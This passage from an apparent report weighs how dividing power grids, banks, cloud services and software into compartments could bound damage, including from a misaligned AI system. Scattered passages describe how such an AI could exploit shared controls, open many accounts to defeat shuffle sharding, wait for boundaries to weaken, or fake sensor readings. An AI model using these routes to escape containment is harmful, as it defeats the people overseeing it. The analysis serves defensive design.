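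The most important assumption is what a power station does when it loses contact with its computer. In the Vulnerable version, the station stops, so coupling still makes failures worse even though the control centre does the same useful work as in the other versions. Real stations generally keep running on local controls, and the computers that monitor substations almost always have batteries. In Italy's 2003 blackout, communication failures prolonged the blackout by hampering restoration, but didn't spread it to more places. So the Intermediate version is closer to how grids have failed than the percolation model is.

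The disagreement with Brummitt and colleagues has another source. Their two networks do the same job, and each connection between them adds load. A communication link carries no power and provides something the grid lacks, so there is no reason to expect the same amount of coupling to be optimal in both cases.

However, Korkali and colleagues tested only random failures, and their control centre always tries to make the smallest possible cuts. A misaligned AI system running the control centre could use the same connections to disconnect customers and generators anywhere those connections reach. They make a good case for coupling as protection against accidents, but not for giving one controller access to everything.

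### Containing failures while keeping the links

Engineers have several ways to get some of the benefits of compartments without permanently giving up connections. The most familiar is planned islanding, in which a grid normally runs as one system but splits along boundaries chosen beforehand when a disturbance threatens to spread. Each island then has to balance its own supply and demand within seconds. An island that produces 900 MW while its customers use 1,000 MW is 100 MW short. If its generators can raise output by only 5%, the limit Korkali and colleagues assumed, they can supply 45 MW of the shortfall, and the operator has to disconnect customers using the other 55 MW. The best boundary is therefore one with little power flowing across it at the time, which may not be the one crossed by the fewest lines.

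Tree partitioning separates regions less completely than islanding, so they can still trade power. Operators switch off just enough lines that neighbouring regions are joined by a single line and the connections between regions form no loops. The flow on each connecting line must then equal the combined surplus or shortage of the regions on one side of it. When a line fails inside one region without cutting anyone off, no region's surplus changes, so the flows on the connecting lines and within the other regions stay the same. The drawbacks are that power has fewer alternative routes and that losing a connecting line splits the grid in two.

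Kaiser, Latora and Witthaut (2020), in *Inhibiting failure spreading in complex networks*, showed that adding lines can also keep a failure from spreading. They call the arrangement a network isolator. In the simplest case, two substations on one side of a boundary each have identical lines to two substations on the other side. Suppose a line fails on the first side, so that one substation there sends 10 MW less across the boundary and the other sends 10 MW more. Each receiving substation gets 5 MW less from one and 5 MW more from the other, so the total it receives doesn't change.

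The general condition is that the matrix of connection strengths across the boundary has rank 1, meaning that all the receiving substations draw on the sending ones in the same proportions. The receiving region is then affected only by a weighted average over the sending substations, as if the other region were one node. A line failure doesn't change how much power that region sends in total, so flows in the receiving region don't change. *Topological theory of resilience and failure spreading in flow networks* (2020) explains the effect by a symmetry in which every route by which the failure would push extra power one way along a distant line has a matching route that pushes it the other way.

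In simulations of the Scandinavian grid, the failure of one line in western Norway set off overloads until the grid broke apart. When Kaiser and colleagues modified two Norwegian substations in the model and added one overhead line to form an isolator, the cascade stayed within western Norway. They also found, for two random networks, that very weak and very strong connections both contain failures better than intermediate ones. Similarly, the threshold contagion in the previous section was most dangerous in a half-divided network.

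The isolator theorem and the argument for tree partitioning cover only line failures. If a power station fails, its region's surplus changes, and power has to come from somewhere else. The theorem also relies on linear equations. When Kaiser and colleagues simulated the British grid with the full equations for alternating current, the isolator reduced the spread significantly but didn't stop it. An isolator also lets some of the effect through if its lines don't quite match, and more gets through as the mismatch grows.

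None of these designs helps much if a region can't survive without its neighbours. *Cascading failures in anisotropic interdependent networks of spatial modular structures* (Vaknin, Bashan and colleagues, 2021) extends the model of Buldyrev and colleagues to a checkerboard of cities, each with internal links and links to the four cities around it. A pair of interdependent networks needs about 2.46 links per node to hold together. A city with too few internal links can stay above that threshold through its links to neighbouring cities, but if enough of those neighbours fail, it falls below the threshold and weakens the next city.

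In one example, the nodes had 2.58 links on average, and 80% of those links ran between cities. Removing ten cities in a row, out of 10,000, brought down the whole system. The amount of damage needed to do this didn't depend on the number of cities, so a bigger system was no safer. When a large enough share of the links stayed inside the cities, only damage on the scale of the whole system could bring it down.

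Reinforced nodes are a more direct way to make regions self-sufficient. These are nodes that keep working, and keep supplying whatever is still connected to them, after the rest of the network has gone. A substation with its own generator is an example. If a share r of the nodes in each network is reinforced, the formula for the interdependent pair becomes

P = p(1 − (1 − r)e^(−aP))²

Once r exceeds about 17.6%, the abrupt collapse disappears, whatever the number of links per node. With four links per node and 18% of nodes reinforced, an initial failure of 39% leaves about 46% of the nodes working instead of none. Larger initial failures still cause larger losses, so reinforcement does not bound the damage, but a slightly larger failure no longer brings down the whole system. The formula assumes that backup supplies never run out, but most substation batteries would not last through a long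 blackout.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years in *28 April 2025 Blackout*. A panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators investigated it. The blackout is a useful test of compartmentalization because the region behind one boundary lost power even though that boundary worked almost perfectly.

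The immediate cause was excessive voltage, which spreads differently from an overload. Grids control voltage largely by supplying or absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy. Absorbing it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When one of them disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, the voltage rose, and other plants disconnected to protect their equipment. Lightly loaded lines also raise the voltage, so too little load on the lines did damage here, the reverse of the three-line example.

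The grid operators' precautions added to the problem. Around noon, power on the grid began to oscillate, and the Spanish and French operators responded by reducing the flow between the two countries, among other measures. Spain's exports to France fell from 2,300 MW to 1,000 MW in two steps, according to the *Foire aux questions* (2025) of RTE, the French operator. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that the measures damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, though it stayed within the operating range. Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but about 42% of that capacity was disconnected at 12:32, and staff had to switch it on by hand.

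The collapse itself took less than half a minute:

- Between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17, three groups of power plants in Spain disconnected. Together with smaller losses, Spain was short of 2,500 MW by 12:33:18.
- At 12:33:19 the peninsula began to fall out of step with the rest of the continental grid.
- At 12:33:21 all alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.
- At 12:33:24 the direct-current link to France, which the operators had set to carry a fixed amount, stopped exporting power from Spain, as ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) records.

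RTE explains that as Spanish plants dropped out, the flow on the alternating-current border lines reversed by itself and ran from France into Spain. The lines helped until the two grids fell out of sync, which made the connection dangerous, and automatic relays then disconnected them. Some customers in the French Basque Country lost power for less than 20 minutes, and several power plants in the southwest stopped, including a nuclear reactor. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance.

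This is about as well as a boundary can perform against an accident. It relied only on a measurement at the border, with no human decision or diagnosis of what had gone wrong. It did not protect the people on the other side. Spain and Portugal's own last defence, which automatically disconnects customers when supply falls short, activated but couldn't stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers takes still more load off the lines, and EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that such schemes sometimes worsen overvoltage. Two Spanish utilities paid for that review and have an interest in who gets the blame, but its finding on this point matches the official panel's.

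Portugal is the more troubling case for anyone hoping to bound damage. ENTSO-E recorded no disconnections of Portuguese generators before 12:33:18, and Spain's energy minister said the panel's first report showed that Portugal's conventional plants had controlled voltage as expected, according to The Sun Malaysia. Portugal still lost power because it shared a compartment with Spain. To avoid the blackout, it would have had to disconnect from Spain within a few seconds and then balance its own supply and demand without warning. The grid separated at the Pyrenees instead, so the blackout covered the peninsula.

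Experts disagree about whether more links would have helped. The research institute SEI argues that weak connections made the system more fragile, since the peninsula's capacity for exchanging power with the rest of Europe is only 2% of its installed generation. The chair of ENTSO-E's board told Reuters that doubling the capacity would not have stopped the blackout or sped up the recovery. He is probably right that it wouldn't have stopped the blackout, because operators have to control voltage locally and a bigger line across the Pyrenees wouldn't have done that for plants in Andalusia. A bigger line might well help in an ordinary power shortage, like the one in the three-line example. The EU is pushing to build more links as part of a plan to secure supplies, according to The Local's *EU seeks better Spain-France energy links after blackout* (2025).

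The existing links were important to Spain's recovery. RTE restored one line to Spain at 12:43, ten minutes after the blackout, and the line from Morocco followed at 13:04. France sent 500 MW at first and 2,000 MW by the evening, which let the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, reconnect customers in stages. Red Eléctrica (2025) called the interconnection crucial to the recovery. A permanent cut at the border would have protected France just as well, but Spain would have had to restart by itself. Portugal began its restart alone, using two power plants that can start without outside electricity, and drew on its links to Spain only later.

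## What dividing a system costs

Premise 6 says that society can afford to divide its infrastructure, and that the division creates no worse fragility than it removes. Even springtails paid something for their compartments, since the more modular networks held smaller populations in the researchers' simulations. For infrastructure there are four main costs:

- Parts that can't share reserves each need their own, so the total is larger.
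- Each part needs its own equipment and staff, even if one set could have served several.
- Exchange between the parts becomes slower, or illegal.
- When one part is in trouble, the others can do less to help it.

The downsides of dividing a system vary widely. British banks incur extra running costs equal to about 2% of their administrative expenses, while in Texas the inability to import power made a deadly blackout worse.

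### What shared reserves save

Suppose each of sixteen areas uses 1,000 MW of electricity on average, with a standard deviation of 50 MW. An operator might hold three standard deviations, or 150 MW, in reserve for each area. If demand follows a bell curve, that reserve would run short about one time in 740. Sixteen separate areas would then need 2,400 MW of reserve in total.

If the areas share their reserves and their demand varies independently, high demand in some areas tends to coincide with low demand in others. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) of independent demands add up, so the standard deviation of total demand is only √16 = 4 times that of one area. A shared reserve of 4 units, or 600 MW, gives the same protection. Separating the areas therefore requires another 1,800 MW of generating capacity, about 11% of average demand.

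A partial division needs less reserve. Four groups of four areas need 2 units each, or 8 in total. In general, splitting a pooled system into m equal compartments multiplies the required reserve by √m, and each compartment holds 1/m of the system. Going from one compartment to four therefore doubles the reserve and cuts the largest possible loss to a quarter, if the boundaries hold. That could be worthwhile for someone worried about the worst case.

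Real demand doesn't vary independently, because a cold spell raises it in many areas at once. If every pair of areas has correlation ρ, a group of n areas needs

reserve = √(n + n(n − 1)ρ) units

| Correlation ρ | One pool of sixteen | Four groups of four | Sixteen separate areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8.7 | 10.6 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 11.7 | 12.6 | 16 |
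| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Even a correlation of ρ = 0.25 cuts the saving from 12 units to about 7. Adding more areas of the same kind doesn't help much, because the pooled reserve can never fall below √ρ times the separate total, which here is half. A link to a distant region with different weather is worth more than a link to a neighboring area.

### Texas in February 2021

Most of Texas runs on its own grid, operated by a company called ERCOT. In February 2021, extreme cold froze power plants there, along with the wells and processing plants that supplied many of them with gas. *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), from an investigation by the US energy regulator FERC and the reliability organization NERC, found that an average of 34,000 MW of ERCOT's generation was unavailable for two days, nearly half of its record winter demand. ERCOT could import at most 1,220 MW through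 its direct-current ties to neighbouring grids.

The cold also hit two neighbouring grid operators, SPP and MISO, but they have many lines to the rest of the eastern United States, where the weather was milder.

| Operator | Power from outside | Most load disconnected at once | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 1,220 MW at most | 20,000 MW | nearly three days |
| SPP | shared in flows of almost 13,000 MW | 2,700 MW | about five hours in total |
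| MISO's southern region | shared in the same flows | 700 MW | over two hours |

The inquiry's final report, NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, records that more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days, and at least 210 people died. It cites an estimate by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that the outages cost the Texas economy $80 billion to $130 billion.

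Weak connections were only part of the cause. The main causes were a shortage of gas and power plants that their owners hadn't prepared for freezing weather, and Texas had far more frozen plants than its neighbours. FERC points out that if ERCOT had been able to import more, SPP and MISO would have received less. MISO was already disconnecting customers at times to keep its lines from overloading, so a 10,000 MW link to Texas might have delivered much less than that.

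But even 5,000 MW would have covered a quarter of the load that ERCOT disconnected at the worst point. It would also have made it easier to rotate the outages among customers, which local companies struggled to do because ERCOT had to disconnect so much. The disconnections also cut power to some gas facilities, because most of those in the inquiry's survey weren't on the lists of customers to protect. That reduced the fuel supply further, although most of the affected gas plants already had fuel problems before the disconnections began.

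The weak links did give the neighbouring grids some protection. Direct-current links don't pass on a fall in frequency, so if the Texas grid had collapsed, it wouldn't have pulled the neighbouring grids out of step. A larger direct-current link would have protected them equally well while carrying more power.

Texas is evidence against separating power supplies, but that is only one way to contain a misaligned AI system. A system that controls one grid could disturb a neighbouring grid through the power lines between them, but it would need a data connection or human help to take over the neighbour's controls. Two operators could therefore separate their control computers and still share reserves. They would need to agree on schedules and warn each other of trouble, as SPP and MISO did in 2021 by keeping a channel open between their control rooms throughout the storm.

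### Ring-fenced banks

The best official figures on duplication and forbidden exchange come from British banking. Since 2019, the largest retail banks have had to keep the deposits of households and small businesses in a "ring-fenced" bank, legally and financially separate from their group's investment banking. If trading losses cause the rest of the group to fail, customers should still be able to withdraw money and make payments. The regime covers five groups: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

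When Parliament debated the ring-fencing law in 2013, HM Treasury, the finance ministry, expected it to add £400 million to £1.2 billion a year to banks' operating costs. An independent panel led by Keith Skeoch later put the extra cost at about £500 million a year. *Appendices to CP10/26* (2026), from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's bank supervisor, gives this as £570 million in today's prices. That is about 2.3% of the ring-fenced banks' administrative expenses in 2025, which were £24.7 billion.

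The banks reported larger costs. They estimated a one-off cost of about £2.9 billion, plus £1 billion a year from forgone business and less efficient use of their capital and cash. They had trouble separating these amounts from their ordinary expenses, and they had an interest in reporting high figures. Some of the cost is also not a loss to society. If investors used to lend cheaply to a trading desk because they expected taxpayers to rescue the bank, its higher borrowing costs after the separation reflect a risk that has moved from taxpayers to investors.

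Some of the rules are hard to defend whatever they cost. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP10/26* (2026) gives examples of sharing that they prevent: junior lawyers can't work for both the ring-fenced bank and the rest of its group, and the ring-fenced bank can't draw on the group's experts in market risk. The rules can also cost customers money. A growing company that needs a product its ring-fenced bank may not sell has to move to the non-ring-fenced part of the group or find another lender. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) notes that retail deposits were about 0.7 percentage points cheaper for banks than wholesale funding between 2010 and 2019. On a loan of £10 million, a wholesale-funded lender that passed on the whole difference would charge £70,000 more a year.

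The Skeoch panel found that ring-fencing had made the big retail banks more resilient and easier to supervise. According to the UK government (2022), the panel judged the regime worth retaining at present but wanted it to be less rigid and to fit better with newer rules for handling failing banks. In May 2026 the government decided to keep the regime but loosen its rules. Under its plans, a ring-fenced bank could use an allowance of up to 10% of its credit-risk-weighted assets for business that the regime otherwise prohibits.

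In July, the Prudential Regulation Authority proposed letting ring-fenced banks share computer systems, staff and other services with the rest of their groups. It expects this to save £28 million to £170 million a year. The consultation closed in October, and the regulator intends to settle the rules in 2027. HM Treasury refused a request from some banks to let funding move more freely between ring-fenced banks and the rest of their groups, because that would make the two financially dependent on each other.

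Britain is keeping the financial boundary and relaxing the operational one. This makes sense for the risk that ring-fencing was designed to contain, because well-written contracts can keep shared services running if the investment bank goes bankrupt. But a contract doesn't stop an intruder in a shared computer system from reaching both banks. The old rules didn't guarantee that protection either, because they allowed both banks to buy services from the same company within the group. Ring-fencing is decent evidence that a country can afford to split large institutions, but it provides little evidence about the cost of splitting their computers.

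### Cloud cells and software compartments

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a design based on ships' bulkheads (*What is a cell-based architecture?*). Engineers build several complete copies of a service, called cells, and assign each customer to one. A fault in one of ten equal cells should then affect only about a tenth of the customers. Each cell has a tested maximum size, and *Why use a cell-based architecture?* recommends growing by adding cells instead of enlarging them.

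In a conference presentation, AWS (2025) advises customers to weigh the gain in resilience against the added complexity and cost, and to choose the size of cells accordingly. The pooling arithmetic gives an idea of one part of that cost. If 10,000 users are active on average and they come and go independently, the standard deviation is √10,000 = 100, and a reserve of three standard deviations is 3% of capacity. Ten cells of 1,000 users each need 9.5%, and a hundred cells of 100 users need 30%. With a million active users, however, a hundred cells need only 3% each. A huge provider can therefore divide its service finely at little cost in spare capacity, while a small one can't. (A refinement called shuffle sharding, which gives each customer a different combination of servers, isolates customers from each other with less duplication.)

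Inside a single program, much of the runtime overhead comes from crossing boundaries between compartments. When one compartment calls another, the processor has to switch permissions and clear anything that shouldn't leak, and it may also have to copy and check the data being passed. If a program makes a million crossings a second and each takes 50 nanoseconds, they use 5% of the processor's time. At 10,000 crossings a second, each could take a hundred times as long for the same total.

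Five per cent is also the overhead limit that DARPA, the US military's research agency, set in a recent call for proposals for compartments as small as a single function. It allows more overhead in return for proportionally more security. *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities* (2023) uses that target as a guide in designing compartments for Morello, a prototype processor based on CHERI. In CHERI, each reference to memory carries its own limits, which the hardware enforces. The target doesn't show how much overhead compartments add in practice, and the paper lists performance as only one obstacle to adoption. Programmers also have to mark the boundaries and shared data in existing software, and sometimes redesign it.

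The performance lost to compartmentalization depends on which components must be protected from which. *SoK* (2024), a survey of software compartmentalization, distinguishes a sandbox, which confines one untrusted component, from mutual distrust, in which every compartment is protected from all the others. Mutual distrust is slower because the software has to enforce protection on every side. A main attraction of compartments for AI is that operators wouldn't need to know in advance which system will go wrong, and that requires mutual distrust. A faster sandbox is enough only if operators know which component to suspect, such as an AI agent they have just installed.

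Ways to reduce the overhead of dividing a system tend to weaken the boundary between compartments. For example, two compartments can exchange data through shared memory, which avoids copying but gives an attacker more opportunities. Shared memory is common in recent designs because it suits existing programs.

Operators can also reduce the burden of division by keeping boundaries weak in normal times and strengthening them when trouble starts, as in the planned islanding of power grids. *SoK* considers changing the boundaries at run time unsuitable against attackers. An attacker can wait for the weakest setting or trigger it, for example by generating a certain kind of traffic. An attacker who corrupts a component while the boundaries are strong can also spread the damage once they weaken. Adjustable boundaries therefore work against accidents, but operators may have to keep boundaries strong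 all the time to contain a misaligned AI system.

### Why very large shocks favour separation

In *Risk Sharing and Contagion in Networks*, Cabrales, Gottardi and Vega-Redondo (2017) work out when the parts of a system, in their case firms such as banks, should share their losses and when they should stay apart. In an earlier version (2014), they describe a set of identical firms that spread their risks by exchanging assets. A shock of random size hits one randomly chosen firm, and every firm linked to it, directly or indirectly, bears part of the loss. A firm defaults if its part of the loss exceeds the value of its assets minus its debts. The best network is the one with the fewest expected defaults.

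A simplified version shows how the trade-off works. Put the firms in groups of s, let each group share losses equally, and let each firm absorb a loss of up to 1. A shock of size L costs each member L/s. If L is at most s, nobody fails, and if it is larger, the whole group fails. So

expected failures = s × P(L > s)

A larger group fails less often, but more firms go down when it does. Suppose the chance that a shock exceeds x is x^(−γ) for any x above 1, where a smaller γ means a heavier tail, or more very large shocks. The expected number of failures is then s^(1−γ). With a hundred firms, the results are:

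| Firms in each group | Lighter tail, γ = 2 | Very heavy tail, γ = 0.5 | Size 5 in 90% of cases, size 1,000 in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |

Sharing a small loss saves a firm that would have failed alone. But if a loss is too large for the group to absorb, every member fails, so a larger group means more failures. Linking all the firms is best with the lighter tail, while keeping them all separate is best with the very heavy tail. In the last column, groups of five do best because they are just large enough to absorb the common shock.

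Cabrales and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model. Shock distributions with thin tails favour one fully linked group, those with fat tails favour the smallest possible groups, and some mixtures favour groups in between. For certain irregular distributions, it is better to keep a large group but remove some of its links. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Dense links between banks make the system more stable when shocks are small, but help spread the damage once shocks pass a certain size.

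At least in the simplified version, complete separation is best only if γ is below 1, where the tail is so heavy that the average shock size is infinite. At γ = 1.5, large shocks are still common enough to make the variance infinite, yet linking everyone is best. So heavy-tailed disasters alone aren't enough to show that a system should be split up. The mixed case is a better argument for compartments, because it needs only a modest chance of a shock that no group could absorb.

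A misaligned AI system could be worse than any of these shocks. An ordinary loss doesn't grow when more firms share it, but an attacker with access to a shared pool may be able to use up everything in it. If that happens, the whole group fails, whatever its size, and the expected number of failures is s. Smaller groups are then always better. They are also always better for someone who cares only about the worst case, because a single shock in this model can destroy at most one group.

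Not everything should be split as finely as possible, because infrastructure faces ordinary accidents as well as misaligned AI. Cabrales and colleagues find that firms facing different kinds of shock belong in separate groups, and suggest that commercial banks might do best in much larger groups than investment banks. By analogy, a country could share electricity reserves across a continent while keeping the computers that control its power stations in small compartments.

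### Who pays for the boundaries

The party that pays for a boundary often isn't the one that benefits most. Suppose a water company could isolate its pumps from its office network for £2 million a year. This would reduce the company's expected losses by £1 million a year, and those of the hospitals, factories and households that rely on it by £5 million. Society would gain a net £4 million a year, but the company would lose £1 million, so it would have no financial reason to go ahead.

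This problem appears in several network models. In a 2011 model by Blume and co-authors, which Cabrales and colleagues summarize, society does best when there are roughly just enough links for a large connected cluster to form. Individual members generally want more links than that because they ignore the extra paths their links create for failures to reach others. In the sandpile model of power grids, two owners could prefer different numbers of links between the same two networks.

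In Cabrales and colleagues' model, no firm wants to be in an oversized group, but firms acting in their own interest can still cause more failures overall. If ten firms each prefer a group of six, six of them will form one and leave the other four in a group that is too small, even if two groups of five would lead to fewer failures.

Private incentives work better when one company owns all the compartments. A cloud provider whose entire service fails may lose customers everywhere, so it has a good reason to pay for dividing the service into cells. But it has little reason to consider losses to people who aren't its customers, such as the patients of a hospital whose records it stores.

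Otherwise, a government has to require the separation or pay for it, and then resist pressure to undo it. The affected firms know what a boundary costs them every year, while the public sees the benefit only in a crisis. British ring-fencing has already come under this kind of pressure. The government raised the threshold from £25 billion of deposits to £35 billion in 2025, a year before it proposed the new allowance. Some ring-fenced banks complained to HM Treasury that rivals below the threshold could use deposits to fund investment banking while they could not. Operators that isolate their AI systems would have the same complaint about competitors that don't. Some banks, though, opposed a looser regime and warned that letting funding cross the fence more freely could undermine depositors' confidence in it.

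## Random failure, targeted attack and the adversary that adapts

Most of the failures so far happened in places determined by chance or the weather, but a misaligned AI system could choose its targets. A division that lowers the average loss from accidents may therefore leave the worst loss unchanged, or even raise it.

### Three ways to choose a target

Let L(g, x) be the loss when trouble starts at a set of places x in a design g. The design includes the links, the boundaries and any extra defences. The three kinds of threat differ in how x is determined.

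| Threat | What determines x | What the designer should minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Random failure | Chance, with probabilities p(x) that don't depend on the harm | The average, Σ p(x) L(g, x) |
| Targeted attack | A fixed rule r, such as "the ten most-connected nodes" | The loss under that rule, L(g, r(g)) |
| Adaptive adversary | An opponent who sees g and picks the most harmful x | The maximum of L(g, x) over all possible x |

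A damage bound has to hold for the maximum loss, which is at least as large as any average loss or the loss under any fixed rule of attack. So a simulated attack can prove that a design is bad, but a design that survives a thousand of them may still fail against another.

Shuffle sharding, the cloud technique that gives each customer a different combination of servers, limits average damage very well but maximum damage poorly. Suppose a service has eight servers and assigns two to each customer, which allows 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 different pairs. If one customer's requests crash every server they reach, only customers with the same pair, about 3.6% of the total, lose service completely. Customers with any of the 12 pairs that share one server with it can still use their other server. If the servers were divided into four fixed pairs instead, the same customer would cut off a quarter of all customers.

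| Harmful accounts, with no servers in common | Customers fully cut off, shuffle sharding | Customers fully cut off, four fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 25% |
| 2 | 21% | 50% |
| 3 | 54% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

An adversary with four accounts whose server pairs don't overlap takes down all eight servers, just as it would without the shuffling. Under random assignment, any particular four accounts have about a 0.4% chance of being arranged this way. But twenty random accounts cover all eight servers about 97% of the time, and a software agent might easily open twenty accounts. Bounding the damage would require a limit on how many accounts one adversary can hold. That requirement is another form of premise 1, that the system starts in only one compartment.

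### Attacks on hubs and on the nodes that join modules

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) is the best-known comparison of accidents with attacks. They built two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, all nodes had roughly the same number of links. The other was scale-free, meaning that most nodes had few links while a few hubs had very many. They removed nodes either at random or from the most connected down, and measured the average number of steps between the remaining nodes.

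Removing 5% of nodes at random did not change the average distance between nodes in the scale-free network, because nearly all of the removed nodes had few links. Removing the most-connected 5% doubled it. In the evenly linked network, random and targeted removal had almost the same effect. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5% at random had no effect, but removing the most-connected 2.5% more than tripled the distance. Removing about the top 3% broke the network apart.

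The Internet figures are weaker evidence than they look. Each node on that map is a whole network belonging to an organization such as an internet provider, and *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* argues that physically attacking such a node is largely meaningless. The map also omits how traffic reroutes after a disruption. *A critical look at power law modelling of the Internet* (2009) adds that the links stand for different commercial relationships, so a path on the map isn't necessarily one traffic can take.

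In a compartmentalized system, the obvious targets are the nodes that join one compartment to another, which may not be hubs at all. Shai, Kenett and colleagues (2014), in *Resilience of modular complex networks*, calculated what happens when an attacker removes only nodes with at least one link outside their own module. In their random networks, two nodes in the same module are α times as likely to have a link as two nodes in different modules. Against random failure, the modules make no difference, and a network with four links per node still holds together until 75% of its nodes have failed. The attack needs far fewer removals if there are few modules. For α = 100, the formulas give these results:

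| Number of modules | Nodes with a link to another module | Nodes the attacker must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 11% |
| 10 | 28% | 28% |
| 100 | 86% | 67% |

With four or ten modules, the attacker has to remove every joining node, but there are few of them. Above about 38 modules, joining nodes are so common that they also hold each module together, and the network collapses before the attacker has removed them all.

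However, a network can fall apart without disaster. After the attack on ten modules, the surviving nodes still form ten largely intact ones. If each can work alone, as a region with enough power stations of its own can, society loses the joining nodes and the exchange between regions but little else. If a worm is spreading, the defender wants the modules separated, which is why Shai and colleagues recommend immunizing joining nodes. The attack does much more harm when compartments depend on each other's services.

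Removing the nodes that join compartments also does more damage if each compartment is fragile inside. Shekhtman, Shai and Havlin (2015), in *Resilience of Networks Formed of Interdependent Modular Networks*, added modules to the interdependent pairs of Buldyrev and colleagues. Each node depends on a partner in the same module, as when a city's power stations rely only on that city's communication towers. With ten modules, four links per node and α = 100 again, removing the 28% of nodes that join modules in one network splits the pair into ten working parts. According to their formulas, randomly losing about another 5% of that network's nodes then brings down all ten. With a dozen or more modules, the system collapses without first splitting into separate working parts.

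Real modules vary in size and shape. Requião da Cunha, González-Avella and Gonçalves (2015), in *Complex networks vulnerability to module-based attacks*, tried a similar attack on ten real networks. They used an algorithm to find the modules, ranked the nodes that join them by how many shortest paths run through each, and deleted those nodes in that order from the largest remaining piece. They compared this with an ordinary attack that ranks all nodes by shortest paths, then repeated the comparison with links in place of nodes. They scored the module-based attack's advantage from 0, meaning none, to 1, the maximum possible.

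| Network | Modularity Q | Advantage, removing nodes | Advantage, removing links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid, western US | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| European roads | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Yeast proteins | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Google+ | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Twitter | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Flight routes | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| *H. pylori* proteins | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| US airports | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
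| *C. elegans* metabolism | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Facebook | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

The advantage grows with modularity, clearly for links (a correlation of 0.87 across the ten networks) and more loosely for nodes (0.53). Facebook is the main exception because the people who connect its modules are mostly also its hubs, so an ordinary attack removes them anyway. The advantage was largest in the power grid, where removing 164 of the 4,941 nodes, about 3%, left no connected piece larger than 197 nodes. An ordinary attack of the same size left more than 3,800 nodes connected. These figures cover only connections, not the flow of power, so they don't predict a blackout.

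A stronger attacker recalculates the ranking after every removal. Network scientists call this an adaptive attack, although it still follows a fixed rule. *Performance of attack strategies on modular networks* (Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves, 2016) compared such attacks with a module-based list of targets drawn up once at the start. On highly modular networks, the fixed list did more damage than recalculated attacks on hubs, and about as much as recalculated attacks on the nodes that lie on the most shortest paths. It also took far less computing time. On an index that rises with both damage and speed, the fixed list scored 15.65 for the European power grid, against 2.73 for the recalculated shortest-path attack and 1.59 for the recalculated hub attack. An attacker who knows where the boundaries are may therefore not need to adapt much.

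They advise rewiring the grid so that more nodes join modules, which would make it less modular and harder to break up. But in a computer network, every extra joining node gives an intruder another path between modules.

### Cascades that stop at a boundary wherever they start

The attackers in these studies can remove any node, but an attacker confined to one module has to spread the damage from there. In threshold contagion, a node fails only after a certain share of its neighbours have failed, and a boundary can stop the damage whichever nodes the attacker starts from. *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* (Snyder, Cai and D'Souza, 2020) extended the two-community model of Nematzadeh and colleagues, keeping its average of 20 neighbours per node and its 40% threshold. The cascades started from either random nodes in community A or that community's most-connected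 nodes.

It took fewer nodes to set off a large cascade when those nodes were hubs. But a cascade could activate all of community B only if a minimum share of links crossed between the communities, and that minimum was the same whether or not the cascade started from hubs. It was between 0.20 and 0.26, depending on how unevenly the links were distributed.

The proof works because, in this model, nodes never switch off and an extra active node never reduces the final total. Starting with all of A active therefore does at least as much harm as starting with any part of it. If that fails to activate the whole of B, no other set of starting nodes within A can do so, and the proof covers every possible starting point in A, as a damage bound would have to.

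The share of crossing links matters so much because it determines how many nodes in B can be activated by A alone. A node in B with exactly 20 neighbours needs nine active ones. If all of A is active and 15% of links cross, only about one such node in 750 has at least nine neighbours in A, and the cascade stalls. If 25% cross, about one in 25 does, which is enough to push other nodes in B over their thresholds and keep the cascade spreading.

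The proof assumes very large random networks with few short loops, in which every module has the same distribution of links and every pair of modules is equally well connected. In simulations with 25,000 nodes, cascades crossed at somewhat lower connectivity than the theory predicted, probably because short loops expose a node to the same failure by several routes. When the two modules had different distributions of links, Snyder and colleagues still found a critical value, but only by simulation and numerical calculation. Below the critical value, some nodes in B can still fail.

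An adaptive adversary would also try to get around the model's rules. It could create new links or start a second cascade in B. It could also send false readings so that a control room counts healthy sensors as failed, which in effect lowers the threshold. The result doesn't cover computer worms, which spread without a threshold.

### Firebreaks for the expected sparks

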